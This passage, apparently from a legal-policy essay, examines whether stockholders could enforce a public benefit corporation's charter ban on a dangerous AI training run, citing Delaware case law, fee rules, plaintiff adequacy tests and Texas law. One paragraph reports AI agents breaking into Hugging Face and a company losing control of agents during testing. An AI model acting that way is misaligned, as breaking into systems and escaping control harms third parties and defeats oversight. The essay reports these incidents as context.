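A stockholder who sued an AI company for neglecting safety would have to plead her case differently, and parts of the opinion could still hurt it. Cook wrote that a plaintiff must plead facts suggesting that the directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests" they have to balance. Morrison Foerster thinks this suggests that directors could defend a decision by showing that they considered any one of the three. On that reading, a board that studied its revenue forecasts and never asked about safety would be protected. A company's lawyers would certainly quote the passage, but that reading is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires directors to balance all three interests, and Cook was dealing with plaintiffs who had ignored two of them.

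In a footnote, Cook also concluded that when § 365(b) protects the directors, it defeats claims against outsiders for helping them. If Anthropic's board made an informed and disinterested decision to start a training run, a stockholder could not get around the protection by suing Amazon for supplying the computing power.

Boards will probably keep better records. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) advises them to show in minutes and board papers that they considered each of the three interests. A stockholder who follows Cook's advice and asks for the records may then find mostly evidence that helps the defense.

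### How many stockholders have sued over a neglected mission?

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, reports that courts had given no direct guidance on PBCs before this decision, although Delaware had allowed the form for 13 years. Searches of the legal press, law firms' commentary and published opinions up to the end of November 2026 found no case, in Delaware or elsewhere, in which stockholders sued a benefit corporation for neglecting its mission. Such searches could miss a suit that settled quickly and drew no press.

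Delaware's ownership threshold does not fully explain this. California and the District of Columbia both let a shareholder bring a suit, called a "benefit enforcement proceeding", on the corporation's behalf when it fails to pursue the public benefit. Neither Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 14623* nor D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* states a minimum holding for shareholders of the company itself. Both statutes also rule out money damages against the corporation for the failure, so a shareholder who won would get a change in conduct but no payment.

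Still, stockholders have had few opportunities to sue. Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to soon. In a small private company, the main stockholders are often the founders who chose the mission, and it is hard to prove that a company has neglected a broadly stated purpose. The absence of suits so far is therefore weak evidence of how stockholders would react to an obvious breach of a flat prohibition.

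### Suits over profitable wrongdoing

Stockholders of ordinary corporations have also repeatedly sued directors for letting a company break the law or endanger people. They usually bring a *Caremark* claim, a derivative claim named after a 1996 Delaware case. The plaintiff must show that the directors, in bad faith, either set up no system for monitoring a serious risk or ignored clear warnings.

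| Company | What triggered the suit | When stockholders sued | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey Energy | A mine explosion killed 29 people in April 2010 | April 2010 | Nothing for the company; $265 million for investors in a separate securities suit |
| Blue Bell Creameries | Contaminated ice cream killed three people, and the company recalled all its products in 2015 | 2017 | $60 million |
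| Boeing | Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019 | November 2019 | $237.5 million |
| Meta (then Facebook) | The press revealed in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data | April 2018 | $190 million |

Massey's stockholders alleged that its managers had deliberately broken mine-safety law because doing so was profitable. In 2011 Vice Chancellor Leo Strine took that claim seriously, writing that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Directors cannot defend an illegal policy by showing that it made money, and the same reasoning should apply to a policy that the company's own charter forbids. But Strine refused to block Massey's sale to another coal company. After the sale, the stockholders no longer owned Massey stock, so they lost their standing, and the court dismissed what was left of their case in 2017.

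Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. A recall left the company so short of cash that it had to take money from an outside investor, which diluted its stockholders. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the resulting suit go ahead. Two years later, the Court of Chancery relied on that ruling to let the main claims against Boeing's directors go ahead, because they likewise had no board-level system for monitoring airplane safety. The judge acknowledged that the passengers' families had suffered most and treated the company and its stockholders as victims too.

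Meta stockholders claimed that the directors had let the company violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. Meta paid the commission $5 billion in 2019. In July 2025, on the second day of trial, the directors settled with the stockholders for less than 4% of that sum.

In all four cases, the stockholders sued after a disaster or scandal had cost them money. The practices behind it had gone on for years, and no comparable suit had stopped them. More recent suits fit the same pattern. In September 2026, an Oklahoma pension fund sued Alphabet's directors over privacy violations, citing more than $2 billion in costs from state enforcement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026). In November, after a $17 billion settlement with state enforcers, a Meta stockholder sued, accusing the company's leaders of choosing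 profit over the safety of young users (Berg, *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*, 2026). McRitchie had sued over similar harms before the settlement, on behalf of diversified investors, and lost.

One earlier suit against Massey is a partial exception. The Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust, which compensates people harmed by asbestos, owned Massey stock. It sued the directors in 2007 over safety and environmental violations, a year after a mine fire killed two Massey workers. In the 2008 settlement, the company agreed to closer board oversight of safety. A stockholder can therefore sue before the worst harm occurs, but the procedural promises won in this suit did not prevent the explosion that killed 29 people less than two years after the settlement.

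### Why the suits come late

The law partly explains the timing. A *Caremark* plaintiff who wants damages must show harm to the corporation, and a company that is making money from dangerous conduct has suffered none so far. Outsiders also rarely learn of the conduct until something goes wrong. A suit under § 124 to enjoin a forbidden training run does not require a loss, so a stockholder could bring it earlier. The four cases therefore cannot prove that stockholders would not bring one.

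But stockholders do sue early when their own money is at stake, often asking courts to block mergers before they close. The plaintiff in the 2012 case on charter violations, a Philadelphia transit authority, relied on a charter clause that entitled holders of different classes of stock to the same payment in a merger. Stockholders evidently know how to enforce a charter against directors, but they have much less reason to enforce a ban on a profitable training run.

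Suing afterwards also works only if somebody can still pay. Boeing survived its crashes, and its directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million. If a disaster bankrupted an AI company, the company's claim against its directors would mainly benefit its creditors, and insurance on the scale of Boeing's would cover less than 0.001% of the $30 trillion of harm assumed earlier. The threat of such a suit might still make directors more careful, but probably not by much if they expect insurers to pay.

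### Lawyers who choose the cases

Stockholders' wishes may matter less than assumed so far, because lawyers start much of this litigation. A plaintiffs' law firm looks for a promising case, finds a stockholder willing to serve as plaintiff, and pays the costs. It collects a fee only if the suit succeeds. The client may own very little stock and have no strong view about the outcome.

Such an arrangement would spare the woman with 100 shares the cost of the suit. It would also keep the share price from affecting the decision to sue. If she wins and the price falls by a fifth, she loses $1,660 on paper, but her lawyer loses nothing. A good fee for stopping a training run would give the lawyer a reason to stop it that almost no stockholder has.

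Lawyers earn the largest fees when a suit recovers money, because Delaware courts then award them a share of it. In *Americas Mining v. Theriault* (2012), the Delaware Supreme Court described typical awards as 10–15% for an early settlement, 15–25% after substantial litigation and up to a third after a trial. At 20%, a settlement the size of Boeing's would earn the lawyers $47.5 million.

Under Delaware's corporate benefit doctrine, when a suit changes a company's conduct without recovering money, the plaintiff's lawyers can ask the court to make the company pay them. The suit must have had merit when it was filed, and it must have benefited the corporation or its stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Tandycrafts v. Initio Partners* (1989) that the benefit doesn't have to be measurable in money. The judge sets a reasonable fee based mainly on what the suit achieved, but also on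 the hours worked, the difficulty of the case and the risk the lawyers took.

Suppose a firm spends 3,000 hours on the suit to stop the training run and values its time at $1,000 an hour. If the court awarded twice the value of that time, the fee would be $6 million, and the firm would need at least a 50% chance of winning to break even. A firm that spent 10,000 hours on a case like Boeing's, for a $47.5 million fee, would need only a 21% chance. The suit over the training run could still be worth bringing when the charter is clear and the facts are public. But a new legal question, such as whether § 367's threshold applies to a flat prohibition, lowers the odds of winning, and the firm has better-paid work available.

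### Would a court pay for an order that lowers the share price?

If the order cut the company's value by $300 billion, its lawyers would also argue that it should not have to pay, because the suit had benefited neither the corporation nor its stockholders. The public would have benefited, but that benefit does not count under the doctrine.

The plaintiff's best reply is that the stockholders bought their shares subject to the charter, and that a corporation benefits when its directors stay within their powers. Delaware judges have awarded fees to plaintiffs who got invalid bylaws struck down or made directors hold votes they owed to stockholders, without requiring proof that the share price rose. The reply seems right in principle, because a charter restriction would be worth little if enforcing it counted as a harm. But no Delaware court appears to have awarded a fee for an order that cost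 stockholders nearly this much, and a judge could accept the argument and still award a small sum. Founders could remove the doubt with a charter provision requiring the company to pay the reasonable fees of a stockholder who successfully enforces the restriction.

Lawyers may also accept a weak settlement because it pays their fees. In the earlier example, with p at 5%, obeying the restriction costs Anthropic $225 billion of expected value, so it would readily pay a law firm $20 million to drop the suit. The settlement could add a safety committee and new reports while the training continued. A court must approve settlements of derivative suits and class actions, which limits such bargains. In *In re Trulia* (2016), the Court of Chancery said it would stop approving merger settlements in which stockholders gave up their claims for minor additional disclosures and the lawyers collected fees.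 But if the woman sues only for herself, she can generally drop the case without anyone's approval.

Stopping the run before trial would be another cost for her and her lawyers. The court normally requires a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post security, which compensates the company if the injunction is later found to be a mistake. The judge sets the amount, but a company losing billions in sales would ask for a very large one. An expedited trial would avoid this cost if it finished before the training did.

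### Stockholder suits against AI companies in 2026

Plaintiffs' lawyers brought many AI cases in 2026. The closest to a suit over a forbidden training run is *Rosen v. Pichai*, which a stockholder filed on 11 November against 13 Alphabet directors and officers. The central allegation is that Alphabet adopted an unlawful strategy of training models on pirated datasets and people's voiceprints (Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training*, 2026). The complaint challenges how Alphabet trains its models even though those models are valuable to the company.

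The stated harm, however, is financial. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the plaintiff complains of a costly "tidal wave of litigation" from copyright holders and others. He also links $169.6 billion of share buybacks to legal risks that he says investors never saw, according to *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026). *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* (Konnath, 2026) describes a similar claim about copyrighted training material, which an Apple stockholder made in August. Songwriters and authors can claim damages from an AI company for work it has taken, but people exposed to a small chance of a future disaster cannot, so this kind of suit has no basis until the disaster happens.

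Other stockholders sued because they wanted more AI, or wanted it sooner. In an earlier Delaware suit, Tesla stockholders accused Elon Musk of moving AI staff and Nvidia chips to xAI, his separate AI company, according to Quartz's *Tesla shareholders just sued Elon Musk for 'brazen disloyalty'*. On 2 October 2026, an Alphabet investor filed a proposed class action over the late release of the Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Chief executive Sundar Pichai had said in May and again in June that the model would arrive in June. The investor alleges that Alphabet concealed "disappointing training results" and a significant delay, which became public when Bloomberg reported in July that the model was months behind schedule, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Lawsuit Says Company Misled Investors About Gemini 3.5 Pro Launch* (2026).

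A safety pause could lead to the same kind of suit as that delay, which was not made for safety. The investor claims only that Alphabet misled people who bought the stock, not that it had to release the model on time. A company that paused for safety would have a good defense if it told investors promptly, but not if it kept promising a launch date.

A company that secretly broke its charter restriction might face a similar claim. If it had told investors it was obeying the restriction, and the share price fell when they learned the truth, those who had bought shares in the meantime could sue for their losses. If the price rose on the news, they would have no loss to recover.

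Several more disputes were about deal terms. Former stockholders of the chip company Groq sued over a roughly $20 billion arrangement with Nvidia, alleging that they got no vote and that the directors had not sought the best price (Law360, *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*). Microsoft investors challenged a 2024 licensing deal as a bailout of insiders who had backed the startup Inflection AI (Adlin 2026, *Microsoft Heads Face Derivative Action Over Inflection AI Deal*).

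By the end of November, no stockholder was known to have sued over the year's safety incidents, or to end or extend a training pause. The best-known incident was in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over it in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California also sued, alleging that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public (Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News). If that is true, most stockholders could not have sued over the other incidents because they could not have known about them.

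On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block the companies from developing AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California business statute, and CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports the groups' argument that the companies knowingly built technology they cannot control. Of all these suits, this one seeks the relief closest to what a charter restriction would require, but the nonprofits did not sue as stockholders.

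In September, after leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google publicly endorsed slowing down AI development, four people sued the companies, alleging that a coordinated slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors. The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit* identifies three plaintiffs as lawyers and the fourth as a California resident, and mentions no stockholdings. The plaintiffs were not asking for faster development. One said she wanted safety standards set by law, not by a private deal.

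OpenAI's stockholders had little opportunity to sue over the Hugging Face attack. The company was private, so it had no market price that could fall, and few stockholders owned the 2% needed for a balancing suit. Anthropic's stockholders have had more opportunity since its listing. Its shares opened at $111.50 and first fell below the $83 offer price on 24 November, during a wider fall in AI stocks, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026).

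Federal law lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus, and it generally measures their loss from a price no higher than the offer price. When the share price fell below $83, Anthropic's new stockholders therefore had a loss they could claim if they found a false statement. A safety pause that lowered the price further would increase that loss and make the case more attractive to a law firm.

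## Would a court hear a small holder who sues for the mission?

Nearly all the stockholders in those suits wanted money. A safety group that bought stock only to enforce a charter would want an order that costs other stockholders money, so the company would argue that the group cannot represent them.

Suppose a nonprofit group buys 100 shares of a listed Delaware PBC whose charter contains the flat prohibition from the first example. Months later, it hears that the company has begun training a model above the stated level without the outside review. The group's stock is worth $8,300, its only evidence is a rumor, and its website calls the company reckless. The group could sue in its own right or bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, which faces far more obstacles.

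### Getting the company's records

Before suing, the group needs evidence. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any stockholder, however small their holding, inspect certain books and records for a proper purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing is one such purpose, and Cooley's *Delaware amends Section 220* (2025) explains that Delaware courts have required only a "credible basis" for suspecting it. An engineer's leaked message might be enough, but a general argument about the dangers of AI would not.

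In 2025, Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records, for demands made after 17 February, according to Mondaq. The Delaware Code now lists nine kinds of record that a stockholder can inspect. The most useful here are the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received for a decision. The list does not include capability tests, training logs or engineers' emails, unless they went to the board.

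Goodwin (2025) describes two exceptions. If certain listed records, such as minutes, do not exist, the court can order their "functional equivalent". It can also order other specific records if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary. Courts had already favored formal board papers, but *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) argues that the amendment still matters because it distinguishes strictly between kinds of record and raises the burden of proof.

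If managers started the run without telling the board, the group may have little to inspect. Founders could reduce this problem by requiring managers to give the board the capability tests and the reviewer's report before it votes on a run. Those documents would then be board materials, which § 220 covers.

The company has five business days to answer a demand for records. If it refuses, the group has to ask the Court of Chancery to order their release, and the training could finish before the court rules. Suing without the records is also risky. Akerman, a law firm commenting on *Drakes Landing*, advises companies to point it out whenever stockholders sue without demanding records first.

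The group's motive could also defeat its demand. In *Simeone v. Walt Disney Company* (2023), stockholder Kenneth Simeone sought records about Disney's public opposition to a Florida law that restricted classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Florida politicians had retaliated by moving against a special tax district that benefited Disney, and Simeone suspected that the directors had put their own politics ahead of the company.

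After a trial, Vice Chancellor Lori Will refused his request. She found no credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, because he had shown only that he disagreed with a business decision. She also found that the purposes he gave belonged to his lawyers, who had approached him about the case.

The safety group has a stronger case on both points. It wants the records for itself, and whether a model exceeded the charter's limit is not a business judgment. It should still describe its purpose as investigating a breach. In 1971, the Minnesota Supreme Court refused records to Charles Pillsbury, who had bought Honeywell stock to get the company to stop making bombs for the Vietnam War. Delaware's courts have been more lenient and generally disregard a second motive once the stockholder has shown a proper main purpose.

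### Holding the right stock and asking the board

A hundred shares are far too few for a balancing suit, which requires $2 million of stock in a listed company. Delaware sets no minimum for other derivative suits, so the group could instead bring one accusing the directors of exceeding the company's powers.

A small holder must have owned its shares when the wrong occurred and must keep them until the case ends. A group that buys shares after reading about a training run is too late to challenge the decision to start it, though it might argue that a later release is a separate breach. A group can guard against this by buying a few shares in each AI company before anything goes wrong.

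The group must then ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test for futility in *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021). For each director, a judge asks whether that person gained a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability. If any of these is true of at least half the directors, the group need not ask the board first. On a board of seven, like Anthropic's, that means four directors.

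This is hard in a balancing suit because directors are usually protected from damages, and owning stock does not by itself give them a conflict of interest. A flat prohibition makes it somewhat easier. Directors who knew about the clause and approved the run anyway may have acted in bad faith, which that protection does not cover. But if the breach made money, the company may have no loss for them to repay, so even these directors could argue they face little risk of liability.

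The group could make the demand instead, but it would then give up the argument that the board was incapable of considering it fairly. Training would probably continue while the directors considered the demand. If they refused, the group would have to show that the refusal was wrongful.

### What the adequacy requirement tests

In a derivative suit, one stockholder decides on their own to represent the corporation, and the result binds the other stockholders. Courts therefore require the plaintiff to represent the others fairly, which is called the adequacy requirement. Delaware and federal courts use similar lists of factors to judge adequacy. The federal list comes from *Larson v. Dumke*, a 1990 appeals court decision. Delaware's list comes from *Youngman v. Tahmoush* (1983) and expressly includes economic conflict with the other stockholders.

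| What the court examines | How the safety group would do |
|---|---|
| Economic conflict with other stockholders | Badly: its order would lower the value of their shares |
| The remedy it wants | Badly, unless the court accepts that the charter requires the remedy |
| Its outside interests compared with its stake in the suit | Badly: it has $8,300 of stock and a public campaign to slow AI |
| Support from other stockholders | Unknown until they vote on a related proposal |
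| Vindictiveness toward the defendants | Depends on what it has published |
| Whether it is the real plaintiff, and how far its lawyers control the case | Well, if it directs the suit itself |
| Its knowledge of the case and commitment to it | Well |

When courts find a plaintiff inadequate, they usually rely on several factors together, but one strong factor is enough if it puts the plaintiff in conflict with the other holders' interests. In Delaware, the defendants have to show that the plaintiff is inadequate.

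A typical economic conflict arises when the plaintiff competes with the company or wants to use the suit as leverage in another dispute. If a rival laboratory paid for the safety group's case, or the group had bet that the share price would fall, a judge would have good reason to dismiss the suit.

A group with an outside motive, such as concern for safety, can still pursue the corporation's claim properly, but the two goals may conflict. If the directors' insurers offered the company $200 million to settle and the training could continue, most stockholders would want the money, but the safety group would want to refuse it.

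### How courts have treated activist stockholders

A federal court applied this requirement strictly in *National Center for Public Policy Research v. Schultz* (2023). The plaintiff, a conservative advocacy group, owned 56 Starbucks shares worth about $6,000. It demanded that the company withdraw its diversity policies, which the group considered illegal. After the board refused, the group sued, alleging breaches of duty and acts beyond the company's power.

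Chief Judge Stanley Bastian dismissed the case with prejudice, which prevents the group from bringing the same claims again. He found that the group was pursuing its own political agenda, had acted vindictively, wanted a remedy that would harm other investors, and had almost no support among them. Its proposals to Starbucks stockholders had won 1% and 3% of the possible votes. His second reason for dismissing the suit was that the group had not alleged that the board's refusal was wrongful. The directors had consulted outside lawyers and experts before refusing.

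The safety group shares many of the Starbucks plaintiff's weaknesses, including a tiny holding and a public campaign. That plaintiff described the policies as beyond the company's power, but this did not help either, because the whole case was a derivative suit. But the Starbucks plaintiff was attacking policies that the directors had chosen under their ordinary powers, and it had no charter clause that prohibited them.

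The Catholic sisters who sued Smith & Wesson had more support. Four congregations had submitted proposals to gun makers for years without result, according to Legal Dive. In December 2023, they sued Smith & Wesson's directors on the company's behalf in Nevada state court. They argued that unlawful marketing of AR-15-style rifles, which gunmen have often used in mass shootings, exposed the company to huge liabilities.

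Nevada law allows a court to require a derivative plaintiff to post security when the suit has no reasonable possibility of benefiting the corporation or its security holders. The judge set the amount at $500,000. The sisters did not post it, lost the case, and sued again in federal court in February 2025.

Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the new suit on 23 March 2026. USCCA's *Smith & Wesson Wins Dismissal in Activist Lawsuit Backed by Anti-gun Nuns*, an account on a gun owners' forum that is hostile to the suit, reports that she doubted that the sisters could adequately represent other stockholders because they put social change ahead of financial gain. Related proposals had won between 26% and 40.6% of the vote, which she took as a sign that most stockholders did not share the sisters' priorities. She also thought the sisters opposed the gun business itself.

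The sisters had not asked the board to sue, and their complaint failed because they had not shown that asking would be futile, as Eslinger (2026) also reports in *Smith & Wesson Brass Beat Catholic Investors' Suit, For Now*. Navarro let them amend the complaint but required the same $500,000 security if they wanted to continue, according to Payne in *Religious sisters lose lawsuit against Smith & Wesson*.

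In England, a derivative plaintiff needs the court's permission to continue. The court first checks whether there is a *prima facie* case, meaning one that would succeed if nobody answered it. Even if there is, the court must refuse permission if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim. Otherwise it weighs several factors, including whether the plaintiff is acting in good faith, as Erskine Chambers' *ClientEarth v Shell* (2023) explains.

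ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, sued Shell's directors over their climate strategy. It owned 27 shares, according to Hogan Lovells' *English Court denies permission for ClientEarth climate claim against Shell directors* (2023). It argued on financial grounds that the directors were failing to protect Shell from the decline of its fossil fuel business.

Mr Justice Trower refused permission in May 2023 after reading the papers, and again in July after a hearing. In his July judgment, *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (High Court, 2023), he gave little weight to the charity's main witness, its own lawyer, who admitted he had no expertise in climate science or economics. Trower also held that balancing climate risk against other business concerns was a "classic management decision" that courts are ill-equipped to make.

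The judge also doubted ClientEarth's motives for suing. In May, he suggested that the charity's main purpose was to advance its own policy agenda, according to Taylor Wessing (2023). In July, he rejected its claim that it had sued out of concern for stockholders, as Law Gazette reports. In November, the Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal. ClientEarth complained in *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023) that the High Court had never considered the merits.

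One part of Trower's reasoning would help a stockholder who sues to enforce a flat prohibition. ClientEarth relied on a Dutch court's order that Shell cut its emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. But the Dutch court had left Shell "total freedom" over how to comply, and Trower concluded that the directors still had discretion. A charter that forbids a particular training run before an outside review gives directors no such freedom.

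These decisions discourage mission-driven suits, but none settles how Delaware would treat one. The permission stage comes from English law. The security requirement in the sisters' case comes from a Nevada statute, and Delaware has no equivalent for derivative suits generally. The Starbucks judge applied a federal procedural rule and Washington State law on the board's refusal. *Simeone* is the only Delaware decision of the four, and it concerned access to records.

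### Does a public benefit corporation change the test?

The safety group could argue that it represents the other stockholders better than the Starbucks plaintiff did, because they all bought stock in a company with a stated public purpose. Under § 364 of the Delaware Code, a PBC's stock certificates must conspicuously state that the company is a PBC. The adequacy requirement protects stockholders' legitimate interests. The group could say that nobody has a legitimate interest in profits that the charter forbids.

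A court could also reason that someone must be able to enforce the public side of a PBC's duties. The people who benefit from the mission cannot sue as beneficiaries, and if courts also turned away stockholders for caring about the mission, only holders with little reason to enforce it could sue. The legislature has already addressed the risk of trivial balancing suits by setting an ownership threshold.

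The company would reply that § 367 added an ownership threshold but left the ordinary tests for derivative suits in place. Section 362 defines a public benefit as a good effect on people or interests other than stockholders "in their capacities as stockholders", so the company would argue that a plaintiff who sues for the public benefit is openly suing for someone else. It could also point out that its stockholders agreed to balance profit and mission, while the group would accept almost any loss of profit.

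The company has the better argument in a suit over how the directors balanced the mission against profit, at least against a group that gives no weight to the stockholders' money, but the group has the better argument if it sues to enforce a flat prohibition in the charter. The trade-off is then already fixed in the charter, and the group asks only that the directors follow it. A judge who called the group an inadequate plaintiff would be saying that obeying the charter is against the stockholders' interests. No Delaware court appears to have decided this question.

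The group's conduct would matter too. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, so a group that opposes building advanced AI at all would oppose the company's purpose, much as the sisters seemed to oppose Smith & Wesson's business. A group that accepts the purpose and asks only for the required review would be in a stronger position, especially if an ordinary investor joined as co-plaintiff or a stockholder proposal had won a respectable share of the vote.

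That vote would be hard to interpret at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the general vote. A proposal they opposed would fail even if every other voting stockholder supported it, so a fair judge would look at how the others voted.

### A committee that can end the case

Even if the group met all these requirements, the board could appoint a special litigation committee of independent directors to investigate the claim and ask the court to dismiss it. Smith & Wesson did this in an earlier derivative suit, unrelated to the sisters. Its three-member committee hired outside lawyers, concluded that the evidence was too weak, and recommended against suing. The suit ended in 2015. According to Orrick, a company that seeks dismissal this way has to show that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for its conclusions.

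Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), a Delaware court that is satisfied with the committee's work may still decide for itself whether the case should end. This gives the safety group some protection against a committee that wants to drop a strong claim because the breach is profitable.

The group could also argue that some of these decisions do not belong to a committee. Directors may reasonably decide that suing their colleagues for damages is not worth the cost. Letting the forbidden training continue is different, because the board had no power to approve it. If a committee could end the suit while the training continued, the directors could in effect remove the restriction without the stockholder vote that a charter amendment requires. The argument is sound in principle but untested in a case like this.

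### Suing in its own right

The group can avoid most of these obstacles by suing the company directly. Under *Tooley v. Donaldson* (2004), Delaware courts decide whether a claim is direct or derivative by asking who suffered the harm and who would benefit from the remedy. If the directors waste $1 billion on a bad acquisition, the corporation suffers the harm and should receive any damages, so the claim is derivative. If they refuse to count a stockholder's votes, she suffers the harm and would benefit from having them counted, so her claim is direct.

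A claim to enforce a training restriction is less obviously direct, because the restriction mainly protects the public. The company would argue that the claim belongs to the corporation because any breach affects all stockholders equally. But a stockholder can have a direct claim without being worse off than the others. Delaware treats a charter as a contract between the corporation and its stockholders, and § 124 allows a stockholder to sue the corporation to stop an act beyond its power. A suit to enforce a charter limit against the corporation is hard to describe as one brought on its behalf.

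If the court accepts that the claim is direct, the group does not have to make a demand on the board, and a special litigation committee cannot end the case. The group also does not have to meet the adequacy requirement for derivative suits, because it represents only itself. It should avoid filing a class action, which has its own adequacy test and would gain the group little, since an order that stops the run for one stockholder stops it for everyone.

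The rule that a plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the wrong no longer applies either. Buying before the breach is still safer, because Delaware judges dislike people who buy stock in order to sue and could resist a suit by a group that bought after learning of the breach.

A direct suit does not help with the records or the cost of the case, and the ownership threshold still applies if the court decides that the real claim is a failure to balance. The group must also persuade a judge to issue the order. The company would say that a halt could cost its investors hundreds of billions of dollars, while the plaintiff has $8,300 at stake. The group would answer that money cannot make up for losing a limit on the company's powers, and that stockholders accepted the cost of that limit when they bought their shares. Even a judge who found the breach clear could hesitate to impose a loss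 of that size.

Even so, a direct suit to stop a clearly forbidden act is the best case a small holder could bring. The group could begin with one share, which would cost $83 at Anthropic's offer price, plus its lawyers' fees.

### Texas and SpaceX

A small holder has even more reason to sue directly in Texas, where a 2025 law, Senate Bill 29, lets companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% of outstanding shares for bringing a derivative suit. The law also narrowed stockholders' rights to inspect records, according to The Texas Lawbook.

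SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is a Texas corporation and has adopted the full 3% minimum holding. *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*, by Deminor, a firm that helps investors bring claims, puts that minimum at about $53 billion, based on SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation at its June 2026 IPO. That is more than 26,000 times the $2 million needed for a balancing suit at a listed Delaware PBC. If SpaceX's rule allows holders to combine their shares, about 2.65 million people with $20,000 each could reach that minimum.

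The cost of a 3% stake moves with the share price. SpaceX expected to sell its shares at $135, according to its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026). National Law Review (2026) reports that they reached $225.64 on 16 June, then fell more than 20% over the following week. At the peak, a 3% stake was worth about $89 billion. Public pension officials who objected to the rule before the listing thought that probably only Musk could meet it, and he is the most likely defendant in such a suit.

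SpaceX also restricts other suits. Its stockholders can sue only individually or derivatively, and they give up the right to a jury, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026). Disputes over how the company is run must go to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if that court cannot hear them, as Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* explains.

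If SpaceX's charter contained the same flat prohibition, a holder of one share might still be able to enforce it. Texas law, like Delaware's, lets a stockholder sue to stop an act beyond the corporation's power, and the 3% rule applies only to derivative suits. The ban on class actions would matter little, since the holder could seek an order stopping the act without a class. But a claim against the directors for any loss would belong to the company, so the 3% rule would apply and almost nobody could bring it.

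A Delaware company can also reincorporate in Texas if its stockholders approve. Founders who rely on derivative suits to protect a charter restriction should therefore make leaving Delaware at least as hard as repealing the restriction.

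## Do holders who pledge their gains to charity escape the conflict?

The safety group was willing to sue but owned only $8,300 of stock. Some holders of much larger stakes have promised to give most of the money away. Anthropic expects about 20% of its shares to go to public purposes, counting its co-founders' pledges, its employees' donations and a new company fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the company and owns a large part of it. If these holders don't want the money for themselves, they might be willing to enforce a charter restriction even if doing so lowers the share price.

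That depends on why they are "mission-aligned". A holder may not care about being rich, may want the money for good causes, or may want the restriction kept even if that leaves less money for everyone. Only the last of these holders has a reason to sue. Not caring about being rich removes an obstacle to suing but doesn't give a holder a motive. Wanting money for good causes is a reason not to sue, because a charity that owns the company's stock can buy fewer malaria nets when the stock falls.

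Anthropic reportedly tries to tell these motives apart when hiring by asking candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fortune, 2026). One candidate, posting anonymously, recalled answering that they would not be happy, because they wanted to do the most good "while building a sustaining business". That person may be very generous and still oppose a halt. The question is a weak test, though, since most candidates can guess which answer the company wants.

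### The co-founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their stock in the company. That 80% was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the pledge at $37.8 billion, using an earlier valuation of Anthropic. The expected gift roughly tripled because the company was worth more, though the pledged share was still 80%.

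Each co-founder held about 243 million shares at the end of September 2026, including some options and unvested stock, according to figures from the amended prospectus in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?*. At $83 a share, that is about $20 billion, and a founder who kept the pledge would retain $4 billion of it. If a court order cut the share price by a fifth, the founder would lose $800 million and the founder's charities would lose $3.2 billion. The $800 million would hardly change how a founder lives. The charities' loss could matter more to people like Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who were discussing which causes do the most good as doctoral students.

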